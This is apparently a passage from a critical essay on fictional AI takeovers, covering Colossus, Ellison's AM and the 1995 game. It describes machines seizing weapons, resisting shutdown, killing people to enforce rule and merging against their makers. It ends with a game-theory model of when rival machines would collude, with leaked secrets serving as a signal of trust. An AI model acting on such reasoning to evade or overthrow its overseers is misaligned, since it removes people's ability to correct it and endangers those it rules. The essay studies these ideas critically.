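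The timing in the second account is slightly wrong. Colossus wants the link before the two machines have exchanged anything, so if wanting requires consciousness, it was already conscious by then. Consciousness also explains less than it seems to, because a conscious machine could be perfectly obedient and a machine with no inner life could follow the five steps above. SF Encyclopedia's account depends instead on Colossus having acquired a new aim.

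The takeover doesn't show whether a defense computer is still obeying its order to prevent war or wants to rule. Either kind of machine would seek information, protect itself and gather weapons. The two would differ mainly in what they did once nobody could threaten them.

In the broadcast, Colossus promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and to extend itself into machines devoted to "the wider fields of truth and knowledge". Hunger can cause wars, so a machine whose only goal was peace might well deal with famine. The pursuit of truth and knowledge is much harder to fit into an order to prevent war, though the film's Forbin did tell the press that Colossus would help with the country's other problems. If that promise was part of its instructions, Colossus may still be following them on an enormous scale.

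Jones seems to have favored the second reading later. BingeBooks' *Colossus and the Crab* reproduces the start of the third novel, where he writes that the rival machines had an "unprogramed ability: initiative" and held the world to ransom "for their own unknowable reasons". But he wrote that recap eleven years after the first book, for readers who might not have read it, so it shouldn't settle what the first book means. The literal reading fits the film better because it explains nearly everything Colossus does with one assumption, that somebody gave it the wrong goal, while the other reading requires an unseen change inside the machine.

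### The World Control broadcast

Speaking as World Control, Colossus offers people "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Both would satisfy the strictest reading of its orders to prevent war, since dead people can't fight.

A machine that cared only about the absence of war ought to prefer killing everybody, since that would end war permanently and leave Colossus with no one to watch. It might still need people to build its new computer, but it wouldn't need the computer if there were nobody left to restrain. Yet Colossus offers people a way to live, and it defends the killings so far as a way "to prevent the death of millions later on". So it apparently cares about human lives as well as peace. It understood that its makers wanted to prevent war because war kills people, but it missed, or ignored, that they also wanted to run their own lives. Colossus is therefore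 a better ruler than a machine that cared only about preventing war, and a much better one than Ellison's AM, which keeps people alive because it hates them.

Colossus expects people to complain about losing their freedom. It replies that "Freedom is an illusion" and that all they will lose is "the emotion of pride". It doesn't say what it means by freedom. If it means that nobody has free will, this is an odd claim to make in the same speech as "The choice is yours." It also wouldn't show that people lose only pride, because a locked cell confines a prisoner whether or not he has free will.

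Colossus has a better argument if it means political freedom. People already live under the rule of other people, and Colossus says that "to be dominated by me is not as bad for human pride" as being dominated by other humans. A Soviet citizen in 1970 might have seen some sense in this. But World Control doesn't die, lose elections or quarrel with other rulers, as human rulers do. Its subjects also can't escape to another country, as the subjects of human rulers sometimes can.

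Colossus ends its argument by predicting that time and events will strengthen its position, and that people will come to defend it out of self-interest, which it calls the most enduring trait in man. Talking to Forbin, it also predicts respect and even love. The prediction about self-interest is safe, because people have good reason to defend a ruler that ends hunger and punishes disobedience with missiles. Love is a stronger claim, and it would be weak evidence that the rule is good, because Colossus decides what people learn, whom they can meet and what happens to anyone who feels differently.

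### "Never!" and "Never?"

Forbin has the last word in the film. Colossus has defeated him but hasn't changed his mind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the film's message as the usual one, that it is "better to be human and idiotic", even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender to machines. The ending does seem meant to make the audience feel that way. But the argument is incomplete, because people who die in a nuclear war lose their autonomy too.

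In the novel, Forbin is in a worse state. According to the plot summary in *Colossus (novel)*, an encyclopedia article, he asks Colossus to kill him after it destroys Los Angeles. Colossus answers with the prediction about love, and Forbin's "Never!" turns into "Never?" In the film, Colossus controls what Forbin does, but the novel's question mark suggests that it may eventually control what he wants.

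A reviewer at the blog Speculiction (2026) finds much of the novel derivative but thinks the ending may be its most interesting part. The reviewer first wondered whether it was an ending at all, then decided that Jones had taken his idea to its logical conclusion. That seems right, because a man who obeys Colossus but hates it may still try to sabotage it, as Forbin does. By the machine's logic, it is safest if its subjects love it as well as obey it.

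Jones answered his own question in *Colossus and the Crab* (1977). In the opening chapter, Forbin, who has just helped destroy Colossus, realizes that his respect for it was "not far short of love" and thinks of himself as Judas.

### The case for its rule

Noessel makes the best case for Colossus. He estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in all of history. For a machine that thinks in numbers, killing a million people to stop humanity from killing another billion would be "a fantastic rate of return".

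Noessel compares this with harm that people already accept. A needle hurts, but it delivers medicine. Families and doctors sometimes step in without an addict's consent when he is a danger to himself. Anyone would grab a toddler heading for a busy road, however much it cried. Noessel also doubts that a more polite machine would achieve much. He argues that scientists have given clear warnings about climate change, and many governments and companies have ignored or attacked them. If evidence isn't enough to make people save themselves, he suggests, somebody may have to force them.

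The relevant number is how many people would die in future wars without Colossus, minus how many die under its rule. The billion deaths aren't quite that number, because Colossus can't bring back anyone who has already died. Nobody knows the true number, but it needn't be small even if a nuclear war would never have happened, since conventional wars have killed several million people since 1970.

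Noessel says that his argument isn't a defense of authoritarian government. He finds the case "slightly more acceptable" for a superintelligence because he presumes that it can foresee disasters better than people can, test many plans before choosing one, and rule without selfish interest. No human dictator can honestly claim these advantages, and it isn't certain that Colossus can either. Viewers learn of its superior judgment mostly from what the characters say, and its lack of selfishness depends on which reading of the story is right, since its rule loses this defense if Colossus woke up and found that it wanted power.

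### Objections to its rule

The comparisons with needles and toddlers are imperfect. A patient normally agrees to the needle, and although a toddler can't agree to being grabbed, its parents stop once it grows up. In the film, the only consent Colossus asks for is a choice between obedience and death, and it doesn't suggest that people will ever be ready to govern themselves.

Noessel's main complaint is that Colossus doesn't explain itself. He thinks a humane machine would have shown people what it foresaw, why it was certain, and what the alternatives were. Colossus instead makes demands and kills people when they don't comply. It might reply that explaining wouldn't have worked, and the climate example gives that some support, but it never tried. It patiently taught Guardian, starting with the multiplication table, but only made a speech to humanity.

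Nobody can correct Colossus's mistakes, such as punishing the Soviets over a deadline while they were obeying. Noessel finds no sign that Colossus can question its goals. A government that made the same mistake might face an inquiry, a mutiny or an election. These checks are slow and unreliable, but Colossus has removed all of them. Even a machine with better judgment than any person would make some mistakes, and over centuries of rule they could do more harm than the wars it had prevented.

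The Cold War ended without a machine dictatorship. Noessel credits public education, reason, some fearmongering, long diplomacy and Petrov, and concludes that Colossus's measures weren't necessary. Survival does show that, but it doesn't show that the danger was small, and nobody in 1970 could have known the result. If the risk of nuclear war had been as high as 2 percent a year from 1970 to 1990, the world would still have had a 67 percent chance of avoiding it. Noessel himself says that people made it "just barely". The lack of any way to correct Colossus is a better objection, because it would still hold if Colossus had been right about the danger.

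### The sequels

*The Fall of Colossus* takes place five years after the takeover, but Jones has moved the story from the 1990s to the twenty-second century without explaining why. BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus* reproduces the novel's opening. Colossus has kept many of its promises. War and famine are over, and the labor that once went into armies now goes into reconstruction. Colossus has set a birth rate for each region, and for each birth over its limit, a region must give up one old, incurably sick or insane person "for disposal". Jones remarks drily that this wasn't very popular but was bearable for anyone who wasn't old, ill or mad.

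The disposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that Colossus cares about human lives. It may care only about the number of people, in which case replacing a sick old man with a healthy baby would be no loss. A machine would act roughly this way if it had learned that its makers wanted people alive but not why.

Other parts of Colossus's rule have no clear connection with preventing war. Hachette's description of *The Fall of Colossus* mentions constant surveillance and a ban on art. Colossus also runs experiments to learn about human emotion, which it still understands poorly. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts one that tests whether an artist will die to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. This knowledge could be useful to a ruler that wants to prevent revolts, so even the experiments might serve Colossus's original purpose.

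A religious movement called the Sect worships Colossus as God. Its leader, Galin, probably doesn't believe Colossus is divine, but he wants power, so the prediction that people would defend Colossus out of self-interest has come true, at least for him. Colossus doesn't exactly encourage the Sect, yet it grants more and more of the Sect's requests. Forbin, now the chief human official under Colossus, suspects that it finds the members useful as spies who understand emotions. Pilgrims call him "Father Forbin", which he hates.

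The Fellowship is a secret group that wants to destroy Colossus. Forbin's colleague Ted Blake leads it, and Cleo, now Forbin's wife, is a member. Forbin joins the plot when Colossus arrests Cleo and sends her to one of its emotion research centers. Martians, who offer their help by radio, supply a mathematical problem that no human can follow, and Blake feeds it into the machine. This works, unlike the programmers' attempt to overload Colossus in the film. Colossus starts making mistakes when it speaks, then breaks down while trying to warn Forbin about a threat from space.

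Forbin then learns that the Martians are on their way. They have tricked him into destroying Colossus, which had been preparing to meet them and was the only thing that might have stopped them.

In *Colossus and the Crab*, the Martians turn out to be the two moons of Mars, which are alive. They demand half of the Earth's oxygen to protect themselves from the Crab Nebula's radiation. Losing that much would kill about a quarter of humanity, roughly a billion people. Blake restarts the original Colossus inside its mountain, but it decides that the Martians should have the oxygen, because the Sun will one day expand and swallow the Earth, and people will then need Mars as a refuge.

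Astronomers expect this to happen in several billion years. Colossus used the same reasoning in the broadcast, when it justified thousands of deaths as a way to prevent millions later. Now it would accept a billion deaths to prevent a much more distant disaster. Forbin refuses to accept this, and dies using a battleship to destroy the machine that collects the oxygen. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a slower method that people can survive. It isn't clear how much credit Forbin deserves, since Colossus had begun to look for a compromise while he was at sea and out of contact. But the compromise was already possible when Colossus chose the plan that would have killed a billion people.

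### Do the sequels reverse the warning?

In the first novel, Dellinger notes, a worried colleague tells Forbin that scientists should be forbidden to read *Frankenstein*. Forbin answers that it should be required reading for everyone else. Jones aims his warning largely at people like the President, who dismissed Forbin's doubts.

The sequels arguably reverse this. Life under Colossus is better for most people than it has ever been, and the rebels who overthrow it nearly destroy the world. Dellinger says the trilogy ends with Colossus staying on as humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. The film's Colossus never offered a point at which its rule might end, though even in the trilogy Colossus would presumably decide when people had learned enough. Noessel worries that a peaceful Earth under World Control would be helpless against hostile aliens unless Colossus had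 prepared for them, as it had in Jones's sequels.

But Colossus is useful against the Martians only because Jones added them to the story. Nobody in the first novel chose it for that purpose, and a lucky benefit is a weak argument for giving it the missiles. The sequels also give good reasons to want an override, in the disposals, the *Mona Lisa* experiment and the decision about the oxygen. SF Encyclopedia's milder judgment, that the later books dilute the warning, is closer to the truth. Their living moons and struggle over the world's air make it easy to forget that the trouble began when a government deliberately built a defense computer without an off switch.

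The second novel adds to the warning by showing that turning Colossus off can become dangerous. Switching it off on the first day would have done little harm, but Forbin only gets a way to do it after five years of its rule. By then Colossus has disbanded the armies and dismantled the missile defenses, and it runs so much of the world that shutting it down takes away nearly everything people depend on, and order starts to break down.

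## AM, the merged war computer that hates its makers

In Harlan Ellison's story, AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, so a shutdown would disrupt nothing. AM doesn't want its prisoners to obey it, love it or keep the peace. It tortures them because it hates them, whereas Colossus does terrible things to protect a goal. Readers have little more than the prisoners' word for AM's motives.

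### Gorrister's account of the war

The first printing of the story, in IF (1967), contains one account of AM's origin, about a hundred words long. Gorrister, one of the five, tells it beside a campfire to calm Benny, whom AM has just blinded for trying to escape. The group has gone through it a thousand times. When Gorrister starts in the wrong place, Benny beats his fist on the floor until Gorrister goes back to the beginning.

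Gorrister says the Cold War turned into a third world war that "just kept going". The war became so complex that people needed computers to handle it, so they sank shafts into the ground and built a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a "Yankee AM". They kept adding parts until the machines had honeycombed the whole planet. One day AM "woke up and knew who he was, and he linked himself". It began "feeding all the killing data" until everyone was dead except the five, whom it brought underground.

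Gorrister never says which machine woke, or that any of them overpowered the others. Popular summaries often add that the American computer woke first and absorbed the other two. The absorption is in the backstory of the 1995 computer game based on the story, and probably spread from there. The Bedlam Files also describes AM assimilating the other computers.

Other accounts leave out the absorption but disagree about the order of events. In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, an article on computers in science fiction, Ower writes that all three networks become conscious, merge and then destroy humanity. In the account on LitCharts, a study-guide site, the computers link themselves into a single entity. In the Encyclopedia.com study guide, they link first and wake afterward. This reverses the order in the magazine, where Gorrister twice says they woke before they linked.

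Ower's version is the closest to Gorrister's, but it still makes the event sound more like an agreement among three machines. Gorrister's AM links "himself", as if one mind woke up already spread across three computers and only had to join its own parts. If that's right, the machines never had to decide whether to trust each other. But Gorrister's wording is weak evidence, because he tries to shorten the tale each time he tells it and doesn't explain how he knows what happened inside the computers.

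Gorrister also names no weapons, nuclear or otherwise, and doesn't explain how AM's data killed anybody. Readers usually assume a nuclear war, and the planet's "blasted" surface makes that likely.

### What the initials stand for

Gorrister gives the initials three meanings before the one AM chooses for itself. They first stood for Allied Mastercomputer and then for Adaptive Manipulator. After the machine became sentient and linked itself up, people called it an Aggressive Menace, "but by then it was too late". Gorrister is presumably simplifying, since it's hard to see why Chinese and Russian engineers would have used a name with English initials. People's confidence declines from the first name, which describes a tool that belongs to someone, to the third, a warning they can no longer act on. Shenoy (2017), in a column for the Indian technology site FactorDaily, places the link-up before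 the second name, but Gorrister mentions it only just before the third.

AM finally drops the words behind its initials and reads them as the English verb. Its name then means "I am", from "I think, therefore I am", the conclusion of the seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes. In his *Meditations*, Descartes tried to doubt everything he could, and imagined a powerful deceiver that faked whatever he saw and felt. He decided that he must still exist, because he couldn't be deceived otherwise. AM takes its name from this conclusion but behaves like the deceiver. It shows its prisoners a bloodless copy of Gorrister's corpse, a false sun and a choir of archangels, and they can't check whether any of it is real.

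Book editions also print the sentence between the story's sections as punched teleprinter tape, which Ellison called AM's "talkfields". The code gives each character five positions, each either punched or blank. That makes 2⁵ = 32 patterns, enough for the alphabet and a few controls, one of which switches the machine from letters to figures and punctuation. One tape reads "I think, therefore I am" and the other says the same in Latin. Many early editions garbled or mirrored the talkfields. According to Ellison, *The Essential Ellison*, a retrospective of his work, was the first book to print them all correctly.

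The tapes don't appear in the magazine, and its text is milder than the one most people now read. The editor, Frederik Pohl, toned down some of the narrator's insults and cut references to sex, which later editions restored.

### Why does AM hate people?

AM explains its hatred to Ted, the narrator, only by measuring it. It enters his mind as a steel pillar covered in neon letters and tells him that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, more than four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the word "hate" stood on every nanoangstrom of them, it adds, this wouldn't equal a billionth of what it feels at that moment. A nanoangstrom is 10⁻¹⁹ meters, thousands of times smaller than a proton, and the circuits are about 6.2 × 10¹¹ meters long. The word would therefore appear about

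6.2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁻¹⁹ = 6.2 × 10³⁰ times,

and AM's hatred is more than a billion times greater. A machine that calculates for a living might well describe a feeling this way. It never gives a reason for the feeling, though.

Ted explains AM's hatred after it has left his mind. People had accidentally made AM sentient but given it no way to use its sentience. It couldn't wander, wonder or belong, and in Ted's words it "could merely be." In a rage, it killed nearly everyone, but it was still trapped, so it kept five people to punish forever.

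This explains rage well but fits AM's situation slightly oddly, because AM doesn't seem powerless. It controls the planet and can raise a hurricane, reshape a human body and produce a bird with a head the size of a mansion. It probably lacks the freedom to do anything except what it already does. The complex fills the Earth but can't leave it. AM's inventions are also mostly secondhand. Ted traces the bird to Norse myth, and he borrows the names of the places the survivors pass through from John Bunyan, H. G. Wells and the Bible. George Slusser, an early critic of Ellison cited by Encyclopedia.com, said that AM can prevent death but can't create life. The bird breathes and sleeps, so that claim holds only if the bird is a kind of illusion.

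In the magazine version, AM never shows a wish to die, though readers sometimes say that it wants to and can't. Ted mentions its "forever time", which suggests that it has no natural end. AM does scrap its own obsolete parts, and the prisoners walk through a valley full of them.

AM's job may matter as much as its confinement. EBSCO describes it as a computer "programmed to wage war", but it has killed all but five people and has no one left to fight. Ted says the five will keep it "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man". The word "proficient" suits an army that trains in peacetime to keep its skills. But AM gets nothing further from these skills, and if it were only protecting itself, it would have had a reason to kill the last five too.

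Ted also blames an "innate loathing" that all machines have always had for their soft, weak makers. He offers no evidence for this loathing, and it would make the rest of his explanation almost unnecessary, because a machine that innately hated people would do so whether or not it felt trapped.

Ellison dropped this part when he explained AM. In the 2013 interview with Toperzer, he called AM frustrated, because it had great powers but was only "plates and steel and gauges" and couldn't go anywhere. He compared it to "the unloved child of a family" that pays it no attention. Ted thinks people's mistake was giving a mind to something that couldn't use it, while Ellison's comparison suggests that they also neglected it afterward, which puts more of the blame on them. This view is more sympathetic to AM than Ted's could be expected to be. But Ellison gave it 46 years after the story came out,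 and nobody in the story tries giving AM friendly attention.

Encyclopedia.com has another theory, that people gave the computers the power to reason but no ethics, and that this lack produced AM's rage. This would explain why AM had no scruples about killing everyone, but it doesn't explain the rage, since a machine with no values ought to be indifferent to people.

### Can Ted be trusted?

Ted insists that he is "the only one still sane and whole" and that AM hasn't tampered with his mind. He says this just after running away and hiding from a smell, while explaining that the other four hate him because he is the youngest and AM has changed him least. Ted doesn't notice the contradiction when he reports that, soon afterward, AM walks through his mind, looks with interest at the "pockmarks" it has made there over 109 years, and inspects the nerve connections it has rerouted.

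Ted is especially unreliable about Ellen. He contemptuously calls her a slut who enjoys having "five men all to herself". There are only four men, counting Ted, but that error is probably Ellison's or the printer's. Ellen comforts Gorrister, cries for Benny and begs the others to get him down before AM hurts him, yet Ted decides that she cares about Benny only for sex. Ower largely takes Ted's word for this and describes her as "a vicious trollop".

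Another problem with Ted's explanation is that the idea of AM as a suffering prisoner may have come from AM itself. Ted says AM went into his mind to make him fully realize why it had done all this, and a torturer has an obvious interest in being seen as a victim. Or Ted may have seen his own state in the machine, since he is trapped, hates everyone around him and thinks they have turned against him.

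None of this makes the whole story a delusion. Ted is more believable when he says things that make him look bad, as when he admits that he fled "like a cockroach". Gorrister's history of the war has nothing to do with Ted's grudges, so there is no particular reason to think Ted has distorted it. The account of AM's power is probably fairly reliable, at least as the prisoners experience it, but AM's motive is much less certain.

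### What AM can and cannot prevent

AM can keep people alive for months without food. When an earthquake swallows Ellen and Nimdok, the fifth prisoner, angels return their mangled bodies and the two are soon walking again, though AM leaves Ellen with a limp. AM can also stop a suicide. But Ted has noticed that the prisoners are "not indestructible" and hopes they might one day "sneak a death past him".

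Ted's chance comes in the ice caverns. Benny, maddened by canned food that he can't open because AM has deliberately provided no can opener, starts eating Gorrister's face. AM lets him, because the violence entertains it and it doesn't intend to let Gorrister die. Gorrister's screams bring down icicles sharp enough to use as spears. Ted stabs Benny under the ribs and Gorrister through the throat, while Ellen drives an icicle into Nimdok's mouth. AM probably mistakes the first blow for part of the fight it is enjoying. By the time it reacts, three people are dead, and Ted has just enough time to kill Ellen.

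The plan could hardly have saved all five of them. AM stops anyone who tries to kill himself, so each of them needs someone else to do it, and the last killer is left alive unless the final two kill each other at the same moment. Ted doesn't say this, and he may not have had time to think about it. He had expected to settle for peace, "not total defeat", but only the others get it.

AM can't revive Ted's dead companions. Ted had earlier concluded that if there was a God, the God was AM, but he now says "he was not God." AM responds by removing every means Ted might use to kill himself. It gives him a soft, mouthless body that can't run headfirst into a wall, hold its breath or cut its throat. This works better than watching him, because AM no longer has to react in time. AM also slows his sense of time until saying one word seems to take ten months. Ted says AM has left his mind intact, and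 he remembers killing his companions.

Whether Ted did the others a kindness by killing them depends partly on how far the reader believes him. He is paranoid, and a reader could suspect that he killed three people because he thought they were plotting against him. Ellen's actions count against this, because she seems to understand at once and kills Nimdok without being told. When Ted kills her, he can't read her expression and thinks, "It might have been thank you," and then, "Please." He would hardly be so unsure if he were inventing an excuse.

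Ellison was surer than Ted that the killings were kind. He told Toperzer that the ending shows "a spark of humanity" that will "do the unspeakable in the name of kindness". Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* also finds hope in the story, and generosity in people who have nothing left to give. Ted thinks that AM has won, and both he and Ellison can be right. Four people have stopped suffering, which is a great deal if AM would have tortured them forever, but AM still has Ted to take its anger out on.

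### God, doubles and hell

In his 1976 article "The Computer as a Symbol of God", Charles Brady reads the story as a "macabre Exodus". The parallels with the Bible are clear. AM sends locusts and manna that tastes of boar urine, and it speaks from a burning bush, as God does in the Book of Exodus when he tells Moses that his name is "I AM". But while the biblical journey leads out of captivity to a land of plenty, the prisoners never leave AM's body, and the food they find at the end of their journey is in sealed cans.

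AM clearly uses religious imagery on purpose, since the angels who bring back Ellen and Nimdok sing "Go Down Moses", a spiritual about freeing the slaves from Egypt. That slightly weakens the case for AM as a symbol of God, because AM may only be imitating God to mock five starving people. Ted finds the limit of the imitation when AM can't raise the dead.

Ower calls AM the opposite of the Christian God of love. He sees a parody of the Crucifixion in the story's opening image, where Gorrister's body hangs upside down, drained of blood. He reads Ted's killing of Ellen as a Christlike sacrifice, because Ted gives up his own escape for a woman he despises. Ted does make a sacrifice, but the comparison is uncomfortable because he saves Ellen by killing her, which Christ didn't do to the people he saved.

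Ower also compares AM with Hal, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Hal's purpose is to provide accurate information, but it has orders to hide the mission's real aim from the two astronauts who are awake. The strain drives it to cut contact with Earth and then to murder. Ower thinks both writers show people building an electronic double out of their own "ignorance and evil". Hal's makers could have prevented the disaster by changing one order, or by telling Hal that they could switch it back on after disconnecting it. AM looks more mysterious by comparison, because nobody can say which part of its design its makers would have had to change.

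Darren Harris-Fain's 1991 article, "Created in the Image of God", concentrates on the narrator and the computer, and there is good evidence for treating them as images of each other. Ted says AM is as thorough as its inventors could have hoped, so people have made a machine that resembles them. AM then turns Ted into what it was, a working mind in a body that can't do anything. Encyclopedia.com points out that both end up without an equal to talk to. But Ted had said that AM couldn't wonder, and in his last pages he says of himself, "I can wonder." His violence also had a different aim from AM's, since he killed to end other people's pain.

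Joseph Francavilla wrote in 1994 about the divided self in this story and in Ellison's later "Shatterday", in which a man dials his own number by mistake and hears himself answer. The idea fits the prisoners better than it fits AM. AM has split each prisoner from their former self, usually by reversing their best quality. Benny was a brilliant theorist and is now half ape. Gorrister marched for peace and planned ahead, but is now indifferent. Three enemies built AM, so it ought to be the most divided character in the story, but it speaks in one voice and never seems to disagree with itself.

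In a 2017 essay, published in a volume on ecology and modern uses of the Middle Ages, Jeremy Withers argued that Dante's *Inferno* influenced Ellison's story. Dante's lowest circle of hell is a frozen lake where the starved Count Ugolino gnaws another man's head. Ellison's prisoners also end up in ice, where Benny bites Gorrister's face. In a higher circle, an endless storm blows the lustful about, much as AM's hurricane throws Ellen and then the others down its corridors. Dante's suicides have become trees that can speak only when somebody breaks them. Ted, who arranged the nearest thing to a group suicide, also loses his human shape and his voice.

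There are too many parallels with Dante's hell for coincidence, but Dante fits every punishment to a sin, while AM punishes the five people in Ellison's story for what humanity did. None of them knows why AM chose them, and Gorrister, who refused on principle to fight, suffers with the rest.

### What the story leaves out about the machines

Ellison described the story as a warning about "the misuse of technology", above all military technology. One very good detail in this warning is that nobody remembers a day when control changed hands. In *Colossus*, a President hands over the missiles in a speech, whereas in Gorrister's account people build "this element and that element" until the machines have spread everywhere. Real governments have automated their command systems in much the same way. Encyclopedia.com overstates how far this had gone when it describes computers as controlling the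 American nuclear arsenal in the 1960s, since people still gave the orders, but a reader in 1967 could see that command systems were becoming more automated.

The rest of the warning lacks detail. Ellison doesn't show anyone giving AM authority over weapons, so readers get no argument for doing so that they could test. Gorrister mentions no off switch or attempt to separate the machines. All he says about people's resistance is that they recognized an Aggressive Menace too late. He covers the decisive step, from a very large computer to one that knows who it is, in half a sentence. Governments would need to limit how large their computers grew if size alone could make a machine self-aware, but if the cause was something else, Gorrister's story gives them no idea what to avoid.

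Ellison may not have been very interested in this. He took the title and part of the inspiration from his friend William Rotsler's cartoon of a rag doll with no mouth. More of the inspiration came from a drawing of a mouthless black figure by the artist Dennis Smith. If Ellison began with the creature Ted becomes, he mainly needed something powerful and cruel enough to make it.

AM doesn't bargain either. World Control at least offers people a choice between obedience and death. In Ellison's story, AM comes closest to bargaining when it tells the starving prisoners they may kill and eat the giant bird. Nimdok demands weapons, and AM supplies two crude sets of bows and arrows and a water pistol.

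This gives AM a weakness that Colossus doesn't have. Colossus gets people to work for it by sparing those who obey, so they have something to lose. AM tortures its prisoners whatever they do, so it had no threat that could have deterred Ted in the cave. It could still make his life worse, and afterward it did, but he had no reason to think that obeying would have spared him. AM loses four of its five victims as a result, though this does little to weaken its rule because it doesn't need anyone's labor.

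### The 1995 game

The computer game, also called *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, explains much that the story leaves out. Ellison designed it with the writer David Sears for the publisher Cyberdreams, although he owned no computer and worked on a mechanical typewriter. He also recorded AM's voice. The game grew out of a question Sears asked him early on, which Ellison had deliberately left unanswered in the story: why had AM saved these particular people? In the game, AM puts each of the five through a separate ordeal based on something in their past.

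| Prisoner | In the story | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Benny | A brilliant professor whom AM has made half ape | An officer who killed men in his own unit |
| Gorrister | A peace campaigner who no longer cares | A man who feels guilty for having his wife committed |
| Ellen | A woman readers see mainly through Ted's contempt | An engineer whose rape has left her afraid of enclosed spaces and the color yellow |
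| Nimdok | A man with an unknown past and a name AM gave him | A Nazi doctor whose research AM uses to keep its prisoners alive |
| Ted | The youngest, who thinks the others hate him | A con man who seduced rich women for money |

This brings the game closer to Dante than the story is, because most of the prisoners are now guilty of something. The scheme works badly for Ellen. Her fear comes from someone else's crime, yet she has to overcome it just as Nimdok has to face his work in a concentration camp. A "spiritual barometer" on the screen rises when the player makes a character behave well, and a high reading improves the chance of defeating AM at the end. Ron Dulin of the video game website GameSpot thought the ethical choices were mostly red herrings that got in the player's way. Most other reviewers admired them, but the game sold poorly.

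Players can win the finished game, although Ellison had promised one that "you cannot possibly win" and still maintained in 2013 that players could only lose more or less nobly. Sears had persuaded him that a game with only bad endings was a mistake. Shenoy counts four endings, three of them close to the story's and one in which the player saves humanity. A more detailed count gives seven, probably because it separates variations that Shenoy groups together. In the best ending, the player destroys AM and wakes 750 people asleep on the Moon. The French and German releases left out Nimdok's chapter, which made that ending harder to reach.

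The game makes characters of the Russian and Chinese computers, which no longer exist separately in the story once AM has linked itself with them. The American AM has absorbed them, but they survive inside it and work against it. They slip into the prisoners' ordeals as guides. After all five prisoners have completed their ordeals, the two computers help turn one prisoner into computer code so that he or she can enter AM's mind, which the game divides into Freud's id, ego and superego.

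The two computers that help the prisoners aren't on their side, though. If the player disables only AM, the other two take over. To make up for AM's loss of power, they let it decide what happens to the last human, and AM turns that person into a blob without a mouth. In another ending, they rejoin AM and wake it up. The only good outcome for people requires the player to shut down all three.

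## Would rival machines join together against their makers?

Colossus and Guardian come from enemy countries, and so do the three war computers that become AM, but no machine in either work stays loyal to its country and fights the others. Jones's plot depends on this, because if Guardian had stayed loyal to Moscow, it would have treated Colossus's missile as an American attack and retaliated, starting the war that both machines were supposed to prevent.

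### Alliance, merger or absorption?

In an alliance, the machines stay separate and cooperate, so either can leave. In a merger, they agree to become one machine. In an absorption, one machine takes over the other, with or without its agreement. A government that hopes to split them up can try to bribe or deceive one of two allied machines, but after a merger or an absorption there may no longer be a second machine to approach.

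The film begins with an alliance between the two machines. When the leaders cut the line, the machines threaten both countries together, each firing a missile and refusing to stop the other's until the leaders restore the link. Accounts conflict on what happens to Guardian afterward. In the University of Southern California essay, Colossus destroys the Soviet machine shortly after their data banks merge. This is almost certainly wrong, and the essay points to no scene where it happens. In RetroZap's review, Colossus announces that it and Guardian "are now one". Noessel writes at Sci-fi interfaces that the combined machine calls itself Unity, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also describes the two computers as a single entity at the end of the film.

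The announcement doesn't prove a merger, though, because a machine that had absorbed its rival could say the same thing. World Control calls itself "I", keeps the Colossus logo, and never mentions Guardian in the speech that Sci-fi interfaces transcribes. Merger is still the better reading, because Guardian had already fired a missile to get the line back and evidently wanted the connection. But Guardian may have wanted a connection without wanting to stop existing separately, and none of these accounts mentions it agreeing to that.

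Jones's novels are clearer about the merger. In the opening of *The Fall of Colossus*, which BingeBooks reproduces, Cleo remembers when the old Colossus "had merged identities with the Soviet Guardian". Jones writes that "Colossus-Guardian" chose the Isle of Wight, and that the new machine's "predecessors", in the plural, designed it. Dellinger likewise describes the computers linking themselves into a "supermachine". TCM's synopsis of the film puts the merger at the moment the line opens, which is too early, since the two still have separate missiles to fire at each other's countries.

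Ellison's three computers also merge, unless AM was a single mind from the moment it became conscious. The 1995 game adds that one computer absorbed the other two, which continue to work against it.

### When does rebelling pay?

Two machines have a reason to join against their makers if each would gain more from a successful revolt than from obeying. Their goals must be compatible enough for the same result to satisfy both. They also need a way to learn about each other and agree on what to do, and each needs a reason to trust the other, since a machine that revolts alone will probably lose.

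Some invented numbers show how these conditions fit together. This is what Colossus gets, depending on what both machines do:

| | Guardian obeys | Guardian rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus obeys | 2 | 2 |
| Colossus rebels | 0 | 3 |

Guardian faces the same choice the other way round. If Colossus puts the chance that Guardian will join at *q*, then rebelling is worth 3*q* on average, while obeying is always worth 2. Rebelling pays only if

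3*q* > 2, or *q* > 2/3.

At 60 percent a revolt is worth 1.8 and Colossus should obey. At 80 percent it is worth 2.4 and Colossus should rebel.

The zero suits the film, though it may look too low for a machine with a nuclear arsenal. Colossus can't aim its missiles at Washington at first, so on its own it can only attack the Soviet Union, and a loyal Guardian would retaliate. A lone revolt would therefore start a nuclear war, which is the worst result for Colossus because its goal is to prevent one.

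Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes. If each machine expects the other to rebel, both rebel, and if each expects the other to obey, both obey. In the second case, their makers might get years of perfect service and never learn that either machine would have preferred a revolt. A long record of obedience from two machines that have never been in contact is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave after making contact.

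The link matters because it can change *q*. Suppose Colossus begins by giving Guardian a 30 percent chance of being willing to rebel. Guardian then sends it something a loyal machine would hardly ever reveal, such as the positions of hidden Soviet missiles. Say a willing Guardian would do this 80 percent of the time and a loyal one 10 percent. Colossus should now put the chance at

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77 percent,

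which is above two-thirds. One leaked secret has been enough to make rebellion worthwhile.

The leaders worried about leaks, and according to TCM, both sides took precautions to protect confidential material before they allowed the link. They seem to have considered only that a leak would help the other country. But leaking secrets was also the best evidence either machine could give that it had stopped working for its own country.

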